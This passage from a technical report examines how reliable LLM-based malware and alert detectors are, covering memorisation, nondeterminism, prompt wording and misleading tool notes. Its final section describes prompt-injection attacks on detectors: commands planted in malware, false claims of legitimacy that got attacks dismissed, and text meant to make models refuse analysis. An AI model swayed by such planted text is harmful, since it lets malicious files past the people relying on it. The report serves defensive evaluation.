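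Chawla and Prasad then trained Gemini further on 200 small files from the 2017 set, and its accuracy on the 2025 files rose to 83.2%. Training on old files can't have made Gemini remember new ones, so its lower accuracy before the training wasn't caused by a lack of such memory. The training may simply have made it more likely to answer "malware", since it caught 30 more malicious files and flagged two more benign ones. A program that always answered "malware" would score 81.1% on this set.

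Recall can also drop sharply between two collections when both are old. The best detector built by Basciano and colleagues combines CLM-8B's answers to 32 questions about a file's behavior with a classifier trained on the model's internal representation of the file. At a fixed threshold, it caught 93.5% of the BODMAS test malware but only 54.8% of the malware from SOREL-20M, a collection first seen in 2017. Both sets were years old when CLM-8B came out, so the training cutoff can't explain the drop of nearly 39 points. A drop as large as the one Chawla and Prasad found is therefore weak evidence of memorisation.

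A better control would test two models with different training cutoffs on the same files, with the type of malware and the share of benign files held steady over time. Suppose one model's training data ends in early 2025 and the other's a year later. If malware had become harder to detect during 2025, both models should do worse on that year's files. If memory matters, the later model should keep most of its score, so its lead over the earlier model would be wider on 2025 files than on 2023 files. Comparing the two leads accounts for the later model being better in general. Further tests would be needed to tell whether the later model remembered particular samples or had learned about new attack methods.

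### Tests an evaluator can run

Testing on samples that first appeared after the training cutoff is the cleanest option, and Evertz and colleagues recommend it where possible. A good score on such files can't come from memory of the files themselves, but it can still come from knowledge of their families. Chawla and Prasad's 2025 set, for example, included AgentTesla and AsyncRAT, which researchers had been writing about for years. The evaluator also needs to know the cutoff, which is hard when a provider can replace the model behind a name, as was the case with the identifiers Choi used.

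Splitting a benchmark by date doesn't rule out that the language model has already seen the test samples. Basciano and colleagues fitted their detector on malware seen up to October 2019, used the last two months of that year to set thresholds, and tested on January to September 2020. Detection held steady over the nine months, which shows that the parts they had trained didn't become outdated quickly. But CLM-8B appeared in September 2026, so it could have learned about malware from any of those months.

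Masking removes hashes, family names, addresses and other identifying text before the model reads the bundle. If the score holds, the model didn't need that text. Basciano and colleagues removed quoted strings and section names from the SOREL-20M test, and the AUROC of the classifier trained on CLM-8B's internal representation fell only from 0.947 to 0.941. The strings alone gave an AUROC of 0.655. So most of the classifier's ability to rank those files came from other evidence, such as imports and capabilities.

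However, masking rarely hides everything. Choi removed family names from the bundles and trained a simple text classifier to guess the family from what remained. It correctly classified 61.1% of the Windows malware, which came from 16 families, and 83.1% of the Linux malware, which came from 10. Always guessing the most common family would have scored 10.5% and 15.4%. A model that had read about these families might recognise them from the same remaining text. A drop in score after masking is also ambiguous, because an attacker's server address is real evidence as well as something the model may remember.

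An evaluator can test whether a detector's verdict depends on superficial details of a program by compiling the same malicious source code with a different compiler and new names and strings. The new file behaves the same but has a different hash. A detector that relied on those details to recognise the old file should then fail. It may also fail because the new build is harder to decompile, so the evaluator needs to rebuild benign programs the same way for comparison. Source code for real malware is often unavailable, which limits how many families this test can cover.

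Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a study that tested models on a newly written, private counterpart to GSM8K, a well-known set of school math word problems, and found accuracy up to 13% lower on it for some model families. They also warn that rewording a benchmark can make it less useful or change its difficulty.

Completion probes, like those on PrimeVul, ask the model to continue a text from its opening. A long exact match is strong evidence that the model saw the text in training. Failing the probe is weaker evidence that it didn't, because a model can remember that a malware family is malicious without being able to recite anything about it. For malware, the probe has to use text that was online, such as a write-up or a distinctive run of strings, rather than the output of an evaluator's own parser. A simpler test would give the model only a sample's hash and ask for a verdict. A hash contains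 no information about behavior, so better-than-chance accuracy on a balanced set would suggest that the model had memorized verdicts.

Evaluators can also keep the test data private, but this makes the result harder for others to check. CrowdStrike's customer alerts are probably the least exposed data in the malware and alert tests, and models without special training did far worse on them than on program files. This gap is consistent with leakage having raised the file scores, but equally consistent with alerts being harder to judge.

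## Does the same artifact get the same verdict twice?

The same artifact often gets the same verdict twice, but not reliably. Choi sent the same evidence bundles to three models ten times each, using the same prompt every time. The label changed at least once on 7% to 37% of the files, depending on the model and the type of file. The choice between alert and no alert changed on up to 30%.

### Where the variation comes from

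The best-known cause is sampling. Most services pick each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and a low temperature widens the lead of the most probable token. Choi used a temperature of 0.1. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model would return "malicious" 55% of the time and "benign" 45%. At 0.1 the split becomes 88% to 12%, and ten calls would all return the same label only about 28% of the time. With a starting split of 70% to 30%, the model would return the more probable label more than 99.9% of the time at 0.1. So at a low temperature, random flips happen mostly when the two labels start out almost equally probable.

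A detector that writes its reasons before its label picks hundreds of tokens. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that each token becomes part of the text the model uses to pick the next one, so an early difference can change everything after it.

At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which removes the random pick, but the output can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that the model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts when given the same short request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the texts diverged further after that.

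The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they are added can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip orders its sums. The same batch gives the same result each time, but customers can't control the batch size because it depends on how many other people are using the service.

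*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that these tiny rounding differences change the chosen token when the top two scores are close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several chips, models and batch sizes and found that the noise was negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding and low-temperature sampling therefore tend to affect verdicts on the same artifacts, those on which the model was nearly undecided.

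Mixture-of-experts models add another source of batch effects. They send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Hydari and Iqbal point out that this routing is calculated rather than random, but that on a shared server it can interact with the makeup of the batch and the load on each expert.

The model names that Choi used don't fix a version, so the provider may also change the model without notice. Ollama Cloud, which served five of the six models, doesn't disclose its hardware or how far it has compressed a model's numbers. It withdrew two other models that Choi had already tested, so nobody can repeat those calls there. Some services let customers set a seed, the starting point for the random picks, but a seed doesn't control batching or model updates.

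### Detectors that gather their own evidence

A detector that can use tools may base its second verdict on different evidence. The system in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) starts from an alert reading only "Suspicious behaviour" and a summary of network logs. One model call chooses up to four ready-made database queries, may write another, and picks keywords for a text search. A second call summarises the results, and a third gives a verdict or sends the case back for one more round.

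If one run searches the logs for failed logins and the next searches for something else, the final model call in each run receives a different summary. Both verdicts could be reasonable given what each run found. In a working SOC, the logs also change between runs, so even a model that always gave the same output for the same input could reach a different verdict.

Sava, Küchler and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE-CPG*, measured how much the verdicts of one such detector vary between runs. The detector decompiles a Windows program, analyses a fixed set of functions, and then lets the model choose up to 30 more to read. The team ran it with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite three times at temperature zero on 200 programs. The runs agreed on 91% of verdicts, and most disagreements were changes to or from "suspicious".

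Thinking Machines removed the batching effect by rewriting the underlying routines so that the sums run in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 replies about Feynman then came out identical. The new routines were slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. A SOC that runs its own model could also trade speed for consistency, but a customer of a hosted service depends on the provider to do so.

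Decision models avoid much of the problem because they don't choose their output at random or write text that could differ between runs. That probably helps explain why Basciano and colleagues saw so few changes in CLM-8B's answers when they repeated their questions.

### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is all-run agreement, the share of artifacts that get the same verdict in every run. It falls as the number of runs rises. If a detector calls a file malicious 95% of the time and benign otherwise, three runs will all agree 86% of the time, but ten will all agree only 60% of the time. The 91% from three runs of TRIAGE-CPG therefore can't be compared directly with Choi's figures from ten.

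Defining the flip rate as the share of pairs of runs that disagree on the same artifact avoids this problem. For the file above, it is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, however many runs there are.

Both measures can flatter a detector that nearly always gives the same answer. Suppose a program ignores the evidence and labels 98% of alerts benign at random. Two runs will agree 96.1% of the time (0.98² + 0.02²), although the program has no ability to pick out the same alerts twice. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

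$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the share of pairs that agree, and $\bar{P}_e$ is the share that would agree by chance given how often each label appears. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so the random program scores 0. *GuardPhish* (2026) measures agreement between five models, rather than five runs of one model, in labelling prompts as phishing or benign. Observed agreement was 0.955 and chance agreement was 0.479, so kappa was 0.476 / 0.521, or about 0.91.

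Kappa, which corrects agreement rates for chance, isn't always needed. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) repeated the judgments of 12 models five times at temperature zero. Agreement never fell below 95.54%, and kappa added so little that the study reported plain percentages. The correction matters much more on a SOC's alert feed, where one label may dominate.

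None of these measures uses the correct answer. A detector that calls every file benign has perfect all-run agreement and a flip rate of zero. (Kappa is undefined in that case, because chance agreement is also perfect.)

### Ten runs on 59 files

Choi's repeat study used 60 files, 15 benign and 15 malicious for each of Windows and Linux, with no two from the same group of near-copies. One malicious Linux file produced a bundle too large for any model to handle, which left 59. The table shows how many files got the same result in all ten runs. "Direct" means the model wrote the label itself, and "Scored claims" means a fixed formula added up the model's claims.

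| Files and model | Same label, direct | Same alert decision, direct | Same alert decision, scored claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 21 of 30 (70.0%) | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Windows, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 of 30 (63.3%) | 26 of 30 (86.7%) | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Windows, GLM-5.2 | 21 of 30 (70.0%) | 27 of 30 (90.0%) | 19 of 30 (63.3%) |
| Linux, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 of 29 (93.1%) | 29 of 29 (100%) | 26 of 29 (89.7%) |
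| Linux, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22 of 29 (75.9%) | 25 of 29 (86.2%) | 24 of 29 (82.8%) |
| Linux, GLM-5.2 | 24 of 29 (82.8%) | 29 of 29 (100%) | 28 of 29 (96.6%) |

Gemini and DeepSeek each changed their label on 11 Windows files. Nine of Gemini's changes switched a file between alert and no alert, compared with four of DeepSeek's. Gemini changed its label on nine of the 15 benign Windows files and two of the 15 malicious ones, so at least seven of its nine alert changes were on benign files. Some of Gemini's false alarms in the main test might therefore have disappeared on a second run, and it might have flagged other benign files instead.

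With so few files, the percentages are rough. The 95% confidence interval for 21 of 30 is about 52% to 83%, and even 29 of 29 is compatible with a true rate of about 88%. Repeat studies tend to be small because repeats multiply the number of calls. *Small Language Models for Phishing Website Detection* (2025) limited its repeat test to 40 websites for this reason. Testing 15 models five times on each website took 3,000 runs, and the full sample of 1,000 websites would have needed 75,000.

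Choi also reports a larger but less demanding comparison, a later re-run on malicious files. Across 1,759 pairs of verdicts on identical bundles, the label matched in 91.8% of pairs and the alert decision in 98.0%. These rates are much better than the ten-run ones partly because each file had only one chance to change. The re-run also left out benign files, which accounted for most of Gemini's instability on Windows. Any verdict changes caused by model updates between the two dates would also count as flips, and the data can't separate them from ordinary variation.

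In every row of the table, the alert decision was less stable with scored claims than with direct labels. The formula always gives the same total for the same claims, but the model lists different claims, or rates them differently, from one call to the next. For Windows files whose verdict changed under DeepSeek, the median distance between the score and the alert threshold was 0.28 points. Raising one claim about suspicious system functions from severity 3 to severity 4 adds 0.55 points, more than that distance.

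A formula makes old verdicts reproducible. Choi recomputed 9,456 verdicts from stored claims, including 2,366 from the two withdrawn models, and every label matched. Any detector can store its labels, but storing the claims also lets a team apply a new formula to old cases without calling the model again.

Run-to-run variation also affects comparisons between detectors. On the 59 files, the accuracy gap between direct labels and scored claims changed by 8.4 to 15.2 percentage points across runs of the same model, though direct labels were more accurate in every run. Sava and colleagues saw balanced accuracy vary by 1.5 points over their three runs on 200 files and drew no conclusions from smaller gaps. By that standard, DeepSeek's lead of four correct Windows verdicts over Gemini in the main malware test is too small to rank them.

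### Public assistants reading email

Bartell (2026), in *How Many LLMs Does it Take to Classify a Suspicious Email?*, tested assistants an ordinary employee might use. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published the study in March 2026. Bartell gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini the same 2,000 emails and the same prompts in six runs. The emails included both legitimate and suspicious messages, all written by people.

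ChatGPT accepted all the emails, but its suspicion scores and categories were highly inconsistent. Copilot processed fewer emails but was reliable and accurate on those. Gemini returned inconsistent, partial or malformed output.

Copilot's good record covers only the emails it processed. An employee who pastes in an email that it won't process gets no help, and if the unprocessed emails were harder than average, its accuracy on the rest overstates how well it would do on all 2,000. Gemini's malformed replies are a separate kind of inconsistency. An employee can ask again, but an automated mail filter needs a rule for handling an email when Gemini returns no label.

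### Repeated scans for vulnerabilities

The closest larger studies are of vulnerability scanning, where the model can report any number of flaws. Two runs can therefore differ in more ways than when the model assigns each file one label.

Snyk (2026), which sells a code scanner, ran five configurations of Claude models on ten small JavaScript projects, five times each. The models reported 158 flaws that Snyk's scanner also reports (counting each configuration separately), and 134 of these appeared in all five runs. They also reported 161 flaws that the scanner does not, of which 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. Snyk used its own scanner as the reference, so these 161 reports aren't necessarily false.

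Variation depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 on its medium setting made five extra reports, all of which appeared in more than one run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same setting made 60, of which 37 appeared in only one run.

The setup in *The History Is the Detector* (2026) is closer to malware triage, because the software gives the model the same list of suspicious code locations to judge in every run. Across ten runs, GPT-5-mini reported between 125 and 147 flaws per run and 243 different flaws in all. Only 56 appeared in every run, and 55 appeared in just one, so the model's judgments varied a good deal even though the candidates were the same. Of the findings that rested on several separate judgments, 73.0% appeared in all ten runs, compared with 15.8% of those that rested on one.

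### What a majority vote can fix

An obvious remedy is to ask several times and take the most common answer. Suppose there are two possible labels and each call is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Ten calls will all agree only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ + 0.2¹⁰). With five calls, the majority is right when at least three are:

$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.8^k\, 0.2^{5-k} = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 \approx 0.94$$

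If each call is right 80% of the time, a majority vote over five independent calls is right 94% of the time, with no change to the model. Voting corrects occasional errors, but it makes the verdict less accurate when the model is usually wrong about an artifact. For example, each call might have only a 20% chance of being right about an attack that looks like routine Windows activity. The majority would then catch the attack only 6% of the time, compared with 20% for a single call.

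A detector's overall accuracy doesn't reveal which of these effects will be larger. Suppose each call has a 95% chance of being right on 70% of files and a 30% chance on the rest. A single call is then right 75.5% of the time on average. A majority vote of five calls is right 99.9% of the time on the first group and 16% on the second, for an average of 74.8%. Voting makes the verdicts much more repeatable but slightly less accurate.

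The second group may be large, because many errors come from the evidence rather than from chance. If packing kept a program's real code out of the bundle, it will be missing from all five calls. Changing the question or the evidence between calls might keep the same error from repeating, although rewording the question also adds variation.

In Snyk's tests, keeping only the flaws reported in at least three of five runs would drop 104 of the 161 reports that didn't match Snyk's scanner and keep at least 134 of the 158 that did. But in one project, all 25 model runs reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker slip commands into a database query. The function only printed the query and returned an empty list, and there was no database to attack. Voting could not distinguish this false report from one in another project, where all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk's scanner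 had missed and that Snyk thinks is probably real.

The voting rule also sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. Suppose each call flags a certain malicious file with probability 0.6 and a certain benign file with probability 0.1. A majority vote over five calls flags the malicious file 68% of the time and the benign one 1% of the time. A rule that raises an alert if any of the five calls flags the file would catch the malicious file 99% of the time, but would also flag the benign one 41% of the time. With four labels there may be no majority, so it makes more sense to vote on whether to alert than on the label.

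The extra calls are fairly cheap. Choi estimates that direct verdicts cost $3 to $6 per thousand files, so five votes on each file would cost roughly $16 to $30 per thousand.

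## How much does the wording of the question change the verdict?

Rewording a question can change far more verdicts than repeating it. Basciano and colleagues found that the decision model CLM-8B changed 0.55% of its verdicts when they asked it the same question about the same programs again, compared with an average of 26.14% when they paraphrased the question.

Evertz and colleagues use the term prompt sensitivity for the problem that minor changes in phrasing can produce very different outputs, and that different models can work best with different prompts. They found the problem in more than 20% of the 72 security papers they reviewed, but their experiments tested four other pitfalls, and they did not measure the size of this one.

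### Four changes that should make no difference

Basciano and colleagues tested three kinds of rewording on 916 Windows programs. The table gives an invented example of each, along with a change of output format, which they did not test.

| Change | Example | CLM-8B verdicts that flipped | Range across ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Is this program malware?" becomes "Would you class this program as malicious?" | 26.14% (average) | Not reported |
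| Inverted question | "Is it malicious?" becomes "Is it benign?" | 1.31% | 1.31% to 61.88% |
| Swapped options | "Malware or benign?" becomes "Benign or malware?" | 0.00% | 0.00% to 35.97% |
| Output format | A one-word answer becomes a record with named fields | Not tested | Not tested |

When one question inverts the other, a flip means the two answers contradict each other, such as "yes, it is malicious" and "yes, it is benign". One must be wrong, so the disagreement rate gives a minimum error rate without any labels. If two wordings disagree on 26% of files, their error rates add up to at least 26%, and the worse wording is wrong on at least 13%.

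Liquid d1-omni-600M, with its 61.88% flip rate, gave contradictory answers on most files. A model that always answered "yes" would do so on all of them. Basciano and colleagues also cite a study by Rafe and Das, who found that swapping yes and no changed 50.5% of Jev's answers on tasks other than malware detection. Choosing the second answer by coin toss would have changed about 50%.

A developer can reduce a model's bias towards "yes" by asking separately whether a file is malicious and whether it is benign, then averaging the results. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.70 that the file is malicious and 0.60 that it is benign. The second answer implies a 0.40 probability that it is malicious, so the average is 0.55. Averaging removes a constant bias, but if the model outputs "yes" regardless of the evidence, the average will be close to 0.5 for every file and won't help separate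 malicious files from benign ones.

CLM-8B had a 0.00% flip rate when the options were swapped, probably because of its design. It turns the file's description and the question into one vector (a list of numbers), turns each possible answer into another, and measures how closely each answer's vector matches the first. The answers have no order, so the model can't favour one because of its position, as a model that reads the options as a list can.

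The same design may explain why paraphrases matter so much. For a yes-or-no question about malware, CLM-8B computes

$$P(\text{malware}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-100\,(c_{\text{yes}} - c_{\text{no}})}}$$

where $c_{\text{yes}}$ and $c_{\text{no}}$ are the similarities of the two answers to the file and question, each between −1 and 1. If a paraphrase moves the difference between them from −0.01 to +0.01, the probability jumps from 0.27 to 0.73 and the verdict flips.

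This doesn't explain why inverting the question, which changes its meaning, flipped so few verdicts. Averaging may be part of the reason. Each question had ten paraphrases, and the average would also be about 26% if three of them flipped 87% of the verdicts and the other seven flipped none.

Outside malware detection, formatting changes that preserved a prompt's meaning moved accuracy by up to 76 points, according to work by Sclar and colleagues that Basciano and colleagues cite. If a model's reply doesn't fit the expected format, the software may also be unable to extract an answer. When Ryan and colleagues asked 13 models to identify signs of attack in malicious Python packages, 22,258 of 73,150 requests (30%) produced no usable answer. The causes included formatting problems, timeouts and other errors.

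### One broad question or many narrow ones

Developers also change prompts to try to get better verdicts. Basciano and colleagues replaced the single question about malware with 32 narrower ones, such as whether the program injects code into another process or encrypts files for ransom. They trained a set of decision trees to weigh the answers. At a threshold that flagged about 1% of benign files, CLM-8B's detection rate rose from 8.82% to 57.90%. All 13 models the team tested ranked the files better this way.

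Much of the gain depended on training. For every model, an untrained rule for combining the answers did worse than even a simple trained one. Narrower questions didn't remove the sensitivity to wording. When the team paraphrased all 32 questions, 23.40% of CLM-8B's final decisions changed, and the figure ranged from 8.61% to 24.16% across the 13 models.

In another experiment, though, vocabulary hardly mattered. The team asked about the same 32 behaviors in plain language, in the terms of MITRE ATT&CK (a public catalogue of attacker behavior), and in the terms of capa (a tool that identifies what a program can do). Questions in the specialist vocabularies ranked the files as well as the plain-language questions did in 37 of 39 comparisons.

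The two results are compatible if a new wording tends to move many scores in the same direction. The files then stay in nearly the same order, but many cross a threshold that the team set for the old wording. The paraphrase test used the old threshold and trees, while the vocabulary test measured only the ranking and probably used a combiner fitted to each version of the questions.

### Prompt strategies for Python packages

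Ryan and colleagues compared five general ways of prompting a model to judge whether a Python file was malicious. The table gives the mean F1 across models and temperatures.

| Strategy | How it works | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The model gets instructions and the file, with no examples | 0.74 |
| Tree-of-thoughts | The model explores several lines of reasoning and can backtrack | 0.67 |
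| Chain-of-thought | The model writes intermediate steps before its answer | 0.58 |
| Self-consistency | The model reasons several times, and the most frequent answer wins | 0.58 |
| Few-shot | The prompt adds a few examples with their answers | 0.23 |

Temperature mattered much less, with means between 0.53 and 0.58. With few-shot prompts, 11 of the 12 open models had F1 scores between 0.14 and 0.22, no better than a program that flagged every file, which would score about 0.18 because 10 of the 103 files were malicious. GPT-4.1 scored 1.0 with few-shot prompts. The team used fixed templates, so the low scores may be due to the particular examples rather than the use of examples in general.

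The best prompting strategy also depended on the model. Gemma-4-31B scored 1.0 with zero-shot prompts and 0.15 with tree-of-thoughts, while Phi-4 scored about 0.15 with zero-shot prompts and 0.75 to 0.82 with tree-of-thoughts. Ten malicious files are too few to establish small differences, but these differences are large. A developer who switched from Gemma to Phi and kept a zero-shot prompt would get a much worse detector.

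When models had to identify signs of attack in a malicious package, changing the prompting strategy mostly replaced one kind of error with another. Almost all the usable answers missed some signs without inventing any, missed some and invented others, or were entirely wrong. Among these answers, the share that missed signs without inventing any fell from 26% with zero-shot prompts to 6% with self-consistency, while the share that both missed and invented signs rose from 67% to 89%. Few-shot prompts had the largest share of entirely wrong answers, at 10%.

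Fully correct answers were rare with every strategy. Only 135 of the 50,892 usable answers (0.3%) listed exactly the right signs, partly because a package often contained eight or nine of them. When partly correct answers also received credit, the choice of strategy explained less than 1% of the variation in scores.

Elaborate prompts also failed to produce a usable answer more often. Each strategy accounted for 14,630 requests, and the published counts imply that roughly 40% to 50% of tree-of-thoughts requests yielded no usable answer, compared with at most 22% of zero-shot requests.

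### What an automated search put in the prompt

Khanna and colleagues at CrowdStrike used an automated search to find a better prompt for alert triage. The new wording raised accuracy on validation alerts from 62.0% to 87.5% without any change to the model, so it must have changed at least a quarter of the verdicts. Training the model on 388,336 labelled alerts later brought accuracy on validation data to 87.7%, barely higher than with the new wording alone.

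The search tool, GEPA, tries a prompt on sample alerts, has a second language model propose edits based on the results, and keeps the versions that score well. With accuracy as the only goal, it produced prompts with rigid cut-offs, such as the one for prevalence. An attack that runs through a widely installed program would always get past that rule.

To steer the search away from such rules, the team had another model rate each candidate prompt from 0 to 1 on five qualities, including whether it avoided rigid thresholds and whether it drew on several fields. The search then maximised accuracy multiplied by the lowest rating. A prompt with 87.5% accuracy and a lowest rating of 0.3 scores 0.26, while one with 72.0% accuracy and a lowest rating of 0.9 scores 0.65.

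The hand-written prompt explained every field and told the model to prioritise notes from CrowdStrike's threat hunters. The best prompt under the new scoring lists the fields without explaining them and asks the model to compare values in relative terms, such as "more typical" and "less typical". It scored 72.0% on validation data but only 66.1% on alerts from a later week.

Khanna and colleagues rejected the prompt with the cut-offs partly because its rules made the confidence scores less reliable. They don't report how it performed on the later alerts, so it's unclear how much accuracy they gave up on new alerts. If its accuracy had dropped as much as the chosen prompt's did, it would still have been far more accurate.

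### When the prompt includes another tool's findings

A prompt often contains findings from other security tools as well as a question. The closest evidence on how such findings affect verdicts comes from vulnerability detection. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested language models on C and C++ functions accompanied by notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Each function came in two versions, one with a known flaw and one with the developers' fix. The notes named risky operations and described the checks that did or didn't protect them.

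Liu and Gao then falsified some of the notes. The falsified notes were either false assurances that a missing check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing or useless. One false assurance was that line 12 checked an index for negative values, but anyone who read the line could see that it only returned an error code.

Accurate notes about the relevant operations raised accuracy by only two points (95% confidence interval −3 to +7). DeepSeek's deepseek-chat caught 75% of 83 flawed functions when it had accurate notes, but 64% when it had false assurances about the operations. False alarms were meant to make the model clear fewer repaired functions, but it correctly cleared 79% of 67, up from 67% with accurate notes.

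The written answers may explain this, because Deepseek-chat disputed the notes in 80% of its answers to false alarms but only 28% of its answers to false assurances. The model seems to look for a check, and find it, when told that the check is missing, but has no reason to look when told that it exists. When Liu and Gao asked the same model to verify each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually recognise a false assurance if told to check.

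They fixed the hypothesis in advance, then repeated the test on seven newer models from four vendors. Measured against verdicts given with accurate notes, false assurances moved verdicts towards their claim by an average of 16 points more than false alarms did (95% confidence interval 10 to 24). Kimi-k2.6 was an exception. It called nearly every function vulnerable and hardly responded to either kind of false note.

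Prompting deepseek-chat to treat assurances as claims to verify raised its detection rate under false assurances from 64% to 82% on one set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on a new set, a difference that could be chance. Liu and Gao had used the first set both to choose this wording from four strategies and to measure its effect, so the larger gain may partly reflect how well the wording happened to suit those functions.

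A more reliable fix was to check each note in a separate call and show the model which claims the code contradicted. On unseen functions accompanied by false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66%. The rate for a second model, qwen-plus, rose from 78% to 84%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

Malware and alert detectors also receive reassuring findings, such as a valid signature or a low severity rating. If models treat these the way they treated the analyser's notes, a mistaken reassurance will do more harm than a mistaken warning, whether it comes from a faulty tool or from text an attacker has planted. But the models in this experiment could check every note against the code, whereas a model that reads an alert record often cannot check a tool's finding.

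### Treating the prompt as part of the detector

A SOC that edits its prompt is running a different detector, even if the model hasn't changed, so it should give every prompt a version number and store that number with each verdict. The version needs to cover the order of the fields and options, any examples, the output format, the code that reads the answer, and settings such as temperature. In the package test, Qwen-3 Coder's F1 with self-consistency was 0 at temperature 0 and 1.0 at temperature 1.

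Testing a detector with one wording doesn't show how much its score depends on that wording. Suppose the prompt in use catches 91% of malware, and nine paraphrases catch between 70% and 93%. The evaluator should report the full range, because a buyer who sees only the 91% can't tell that rewording the prompt could lower detection to 70%. The evaluator should also rerun the original prompt unchanged to find out how many verdicts change without any rewording. If the developer then adopts the paraphrase that scored 93%, the detector needs a new test on files that weren't used to choose the paraphrase, because the best of ten scores is probably partly due to luck.

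Any change to the wording also requires a new threshold. Suppose a detector raises an alert at scores above 0.80 because only 1% of benign files score that high, and a new wording adds 0.05 to every score. The ranking stays the same, but benign files that used to score between 0.75 and 0.80 now raise alerts. If 3% of benign files were in that range, the false positive rate rises from 1% to 4%. Moving the threshold to 0.85 brings the rate back to 1%. A separate calibrator like CrowdStrike's also needs updating, because it was trained on reasoning that the old prompt produced.

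Setting a threshold takes many files. Basciano and colleagues set their thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate using 2,785 benign files, of which about 27 were false positives. On new files, the rates still ranged from 0.95% to 1.91%. At Choi's estimated price for direct verdicts, running that many files again would cost less than $20. Collecting and labelling them costs far more, but a SOC can reuse them after each edit to the prompt until its software or the attacks it faces have changed too much.

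## Can text inside the analysed artifact change the verdict?

Text inside the artifact can change the verdict. In published tests, commands planted in an artifact have mostly failed, but false claims that the artifact is legitimate have changed many verdicts. An early example of a planted command is in Skynet, a malicious Windows program that someone anonymously uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. The command was aimed at AI models that analyse malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, did not follow the command when tested and continued analysing the program.

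The program looked half-finished, and Check Point Research could only guess why its author had included the command. The team thought the command was poorly written and expected more sophisticated attempts to follow. The failure of one poorly written command on two models, both now old, is weak evidence that detectors are safe.

### Why the model can't separate evidence from instructions

A detector's prompt joins the developer's instructions and the evidence bundle into one stream of text, and the attacker wrote part of the bundle. Whoever makes a program, package or email also supplies its strings, comments or body text. In the PowerPoint alert, an attacker could have influenced the command line, but the file's prevalence and the rule's track record came from CrowdStrike's own data.

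In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with the older problem of attackers slipping commands into database queries. Database developers solved that problem by sending the query and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such division, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whether the developer or the attacker wrote it. David C thinks developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection and should design systems to limit the damage.

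Developers can train a model to give their own instructions priority over commands in the data, which may be why crude commands so often fail. That training does less against a false claim of legitimacy, because the claim contains no command. It gives the model a reason to think the artifact is harmless, and a detector has to weigh such reasons. A publisher's name is useful evidence if it is genuine, but the model can't tell whether it is from the text alone.

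Malware authors have tried this too. The security company Koi found a malicious package on npm, the public JavaScript repository, that contained a planted claim that its code was legitimate. Koi doesn't know whether the claim fooled any scanner.

### Commands against false explanations

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested both kinds of text on alert triage. The alerts came from a simulated company network modelled on Google's published infrastructure, and the models were instructed to treat every field as untrusted data. Fixed commands made Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite dismiss one extra attack but did not make Gemini 4 dismiss any extra attacks.

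Canale then used another model as an adaptive attacker. The model wrote text for the fields that a real attacker would control, saw only the verdict, and tried again. The texts that worked were false explanations for the activity, not commands.

Flash-Lite dismissed 19 of 46 attacks before the attacker planted any text. Planted text got 22% of the remaining attacks dismissed on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts, bringing the total to about 34 of 46. Gemini 4 dismissed 4 of 28 attacks without planted text. The first attempt with planted text got 17% of the rest dismissed, and three more attempts got no others dismissed.

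A test with a single attempt would have found less than half of the damage to Flash-Lite. An attacker usually can't see whether a SOC has closed an alert, but can practise on the same commercial model beforehand. The rates in the simulation may not match those in a real network, but it shows that a model's resistance to commands doesn't reliably predict its resistance to false explanations.

The same weakness appears with program files. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) found in *ALIBI* that false claims of legitimacy changed verdicts on malware to benign. A defensive prompt roughly halved the number of these verdicts, but 42.9% of malicious samples still passed as benign.

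### Text that stops the model from answering

Attackers can also benefit if the model gives no verdict. In June 2026, malicious packages on npm and PyPI contained text apparently meant to trigger the safety filters around commercial models, so that the models would refuse to analyse the files.

For *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) of the software security company JFrog gave one of the npm files to several models. Claude's filter blocked the analysis however he submitted the file. Gemini's blocked it through the programming interface but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model identified both the malware and the planted text.

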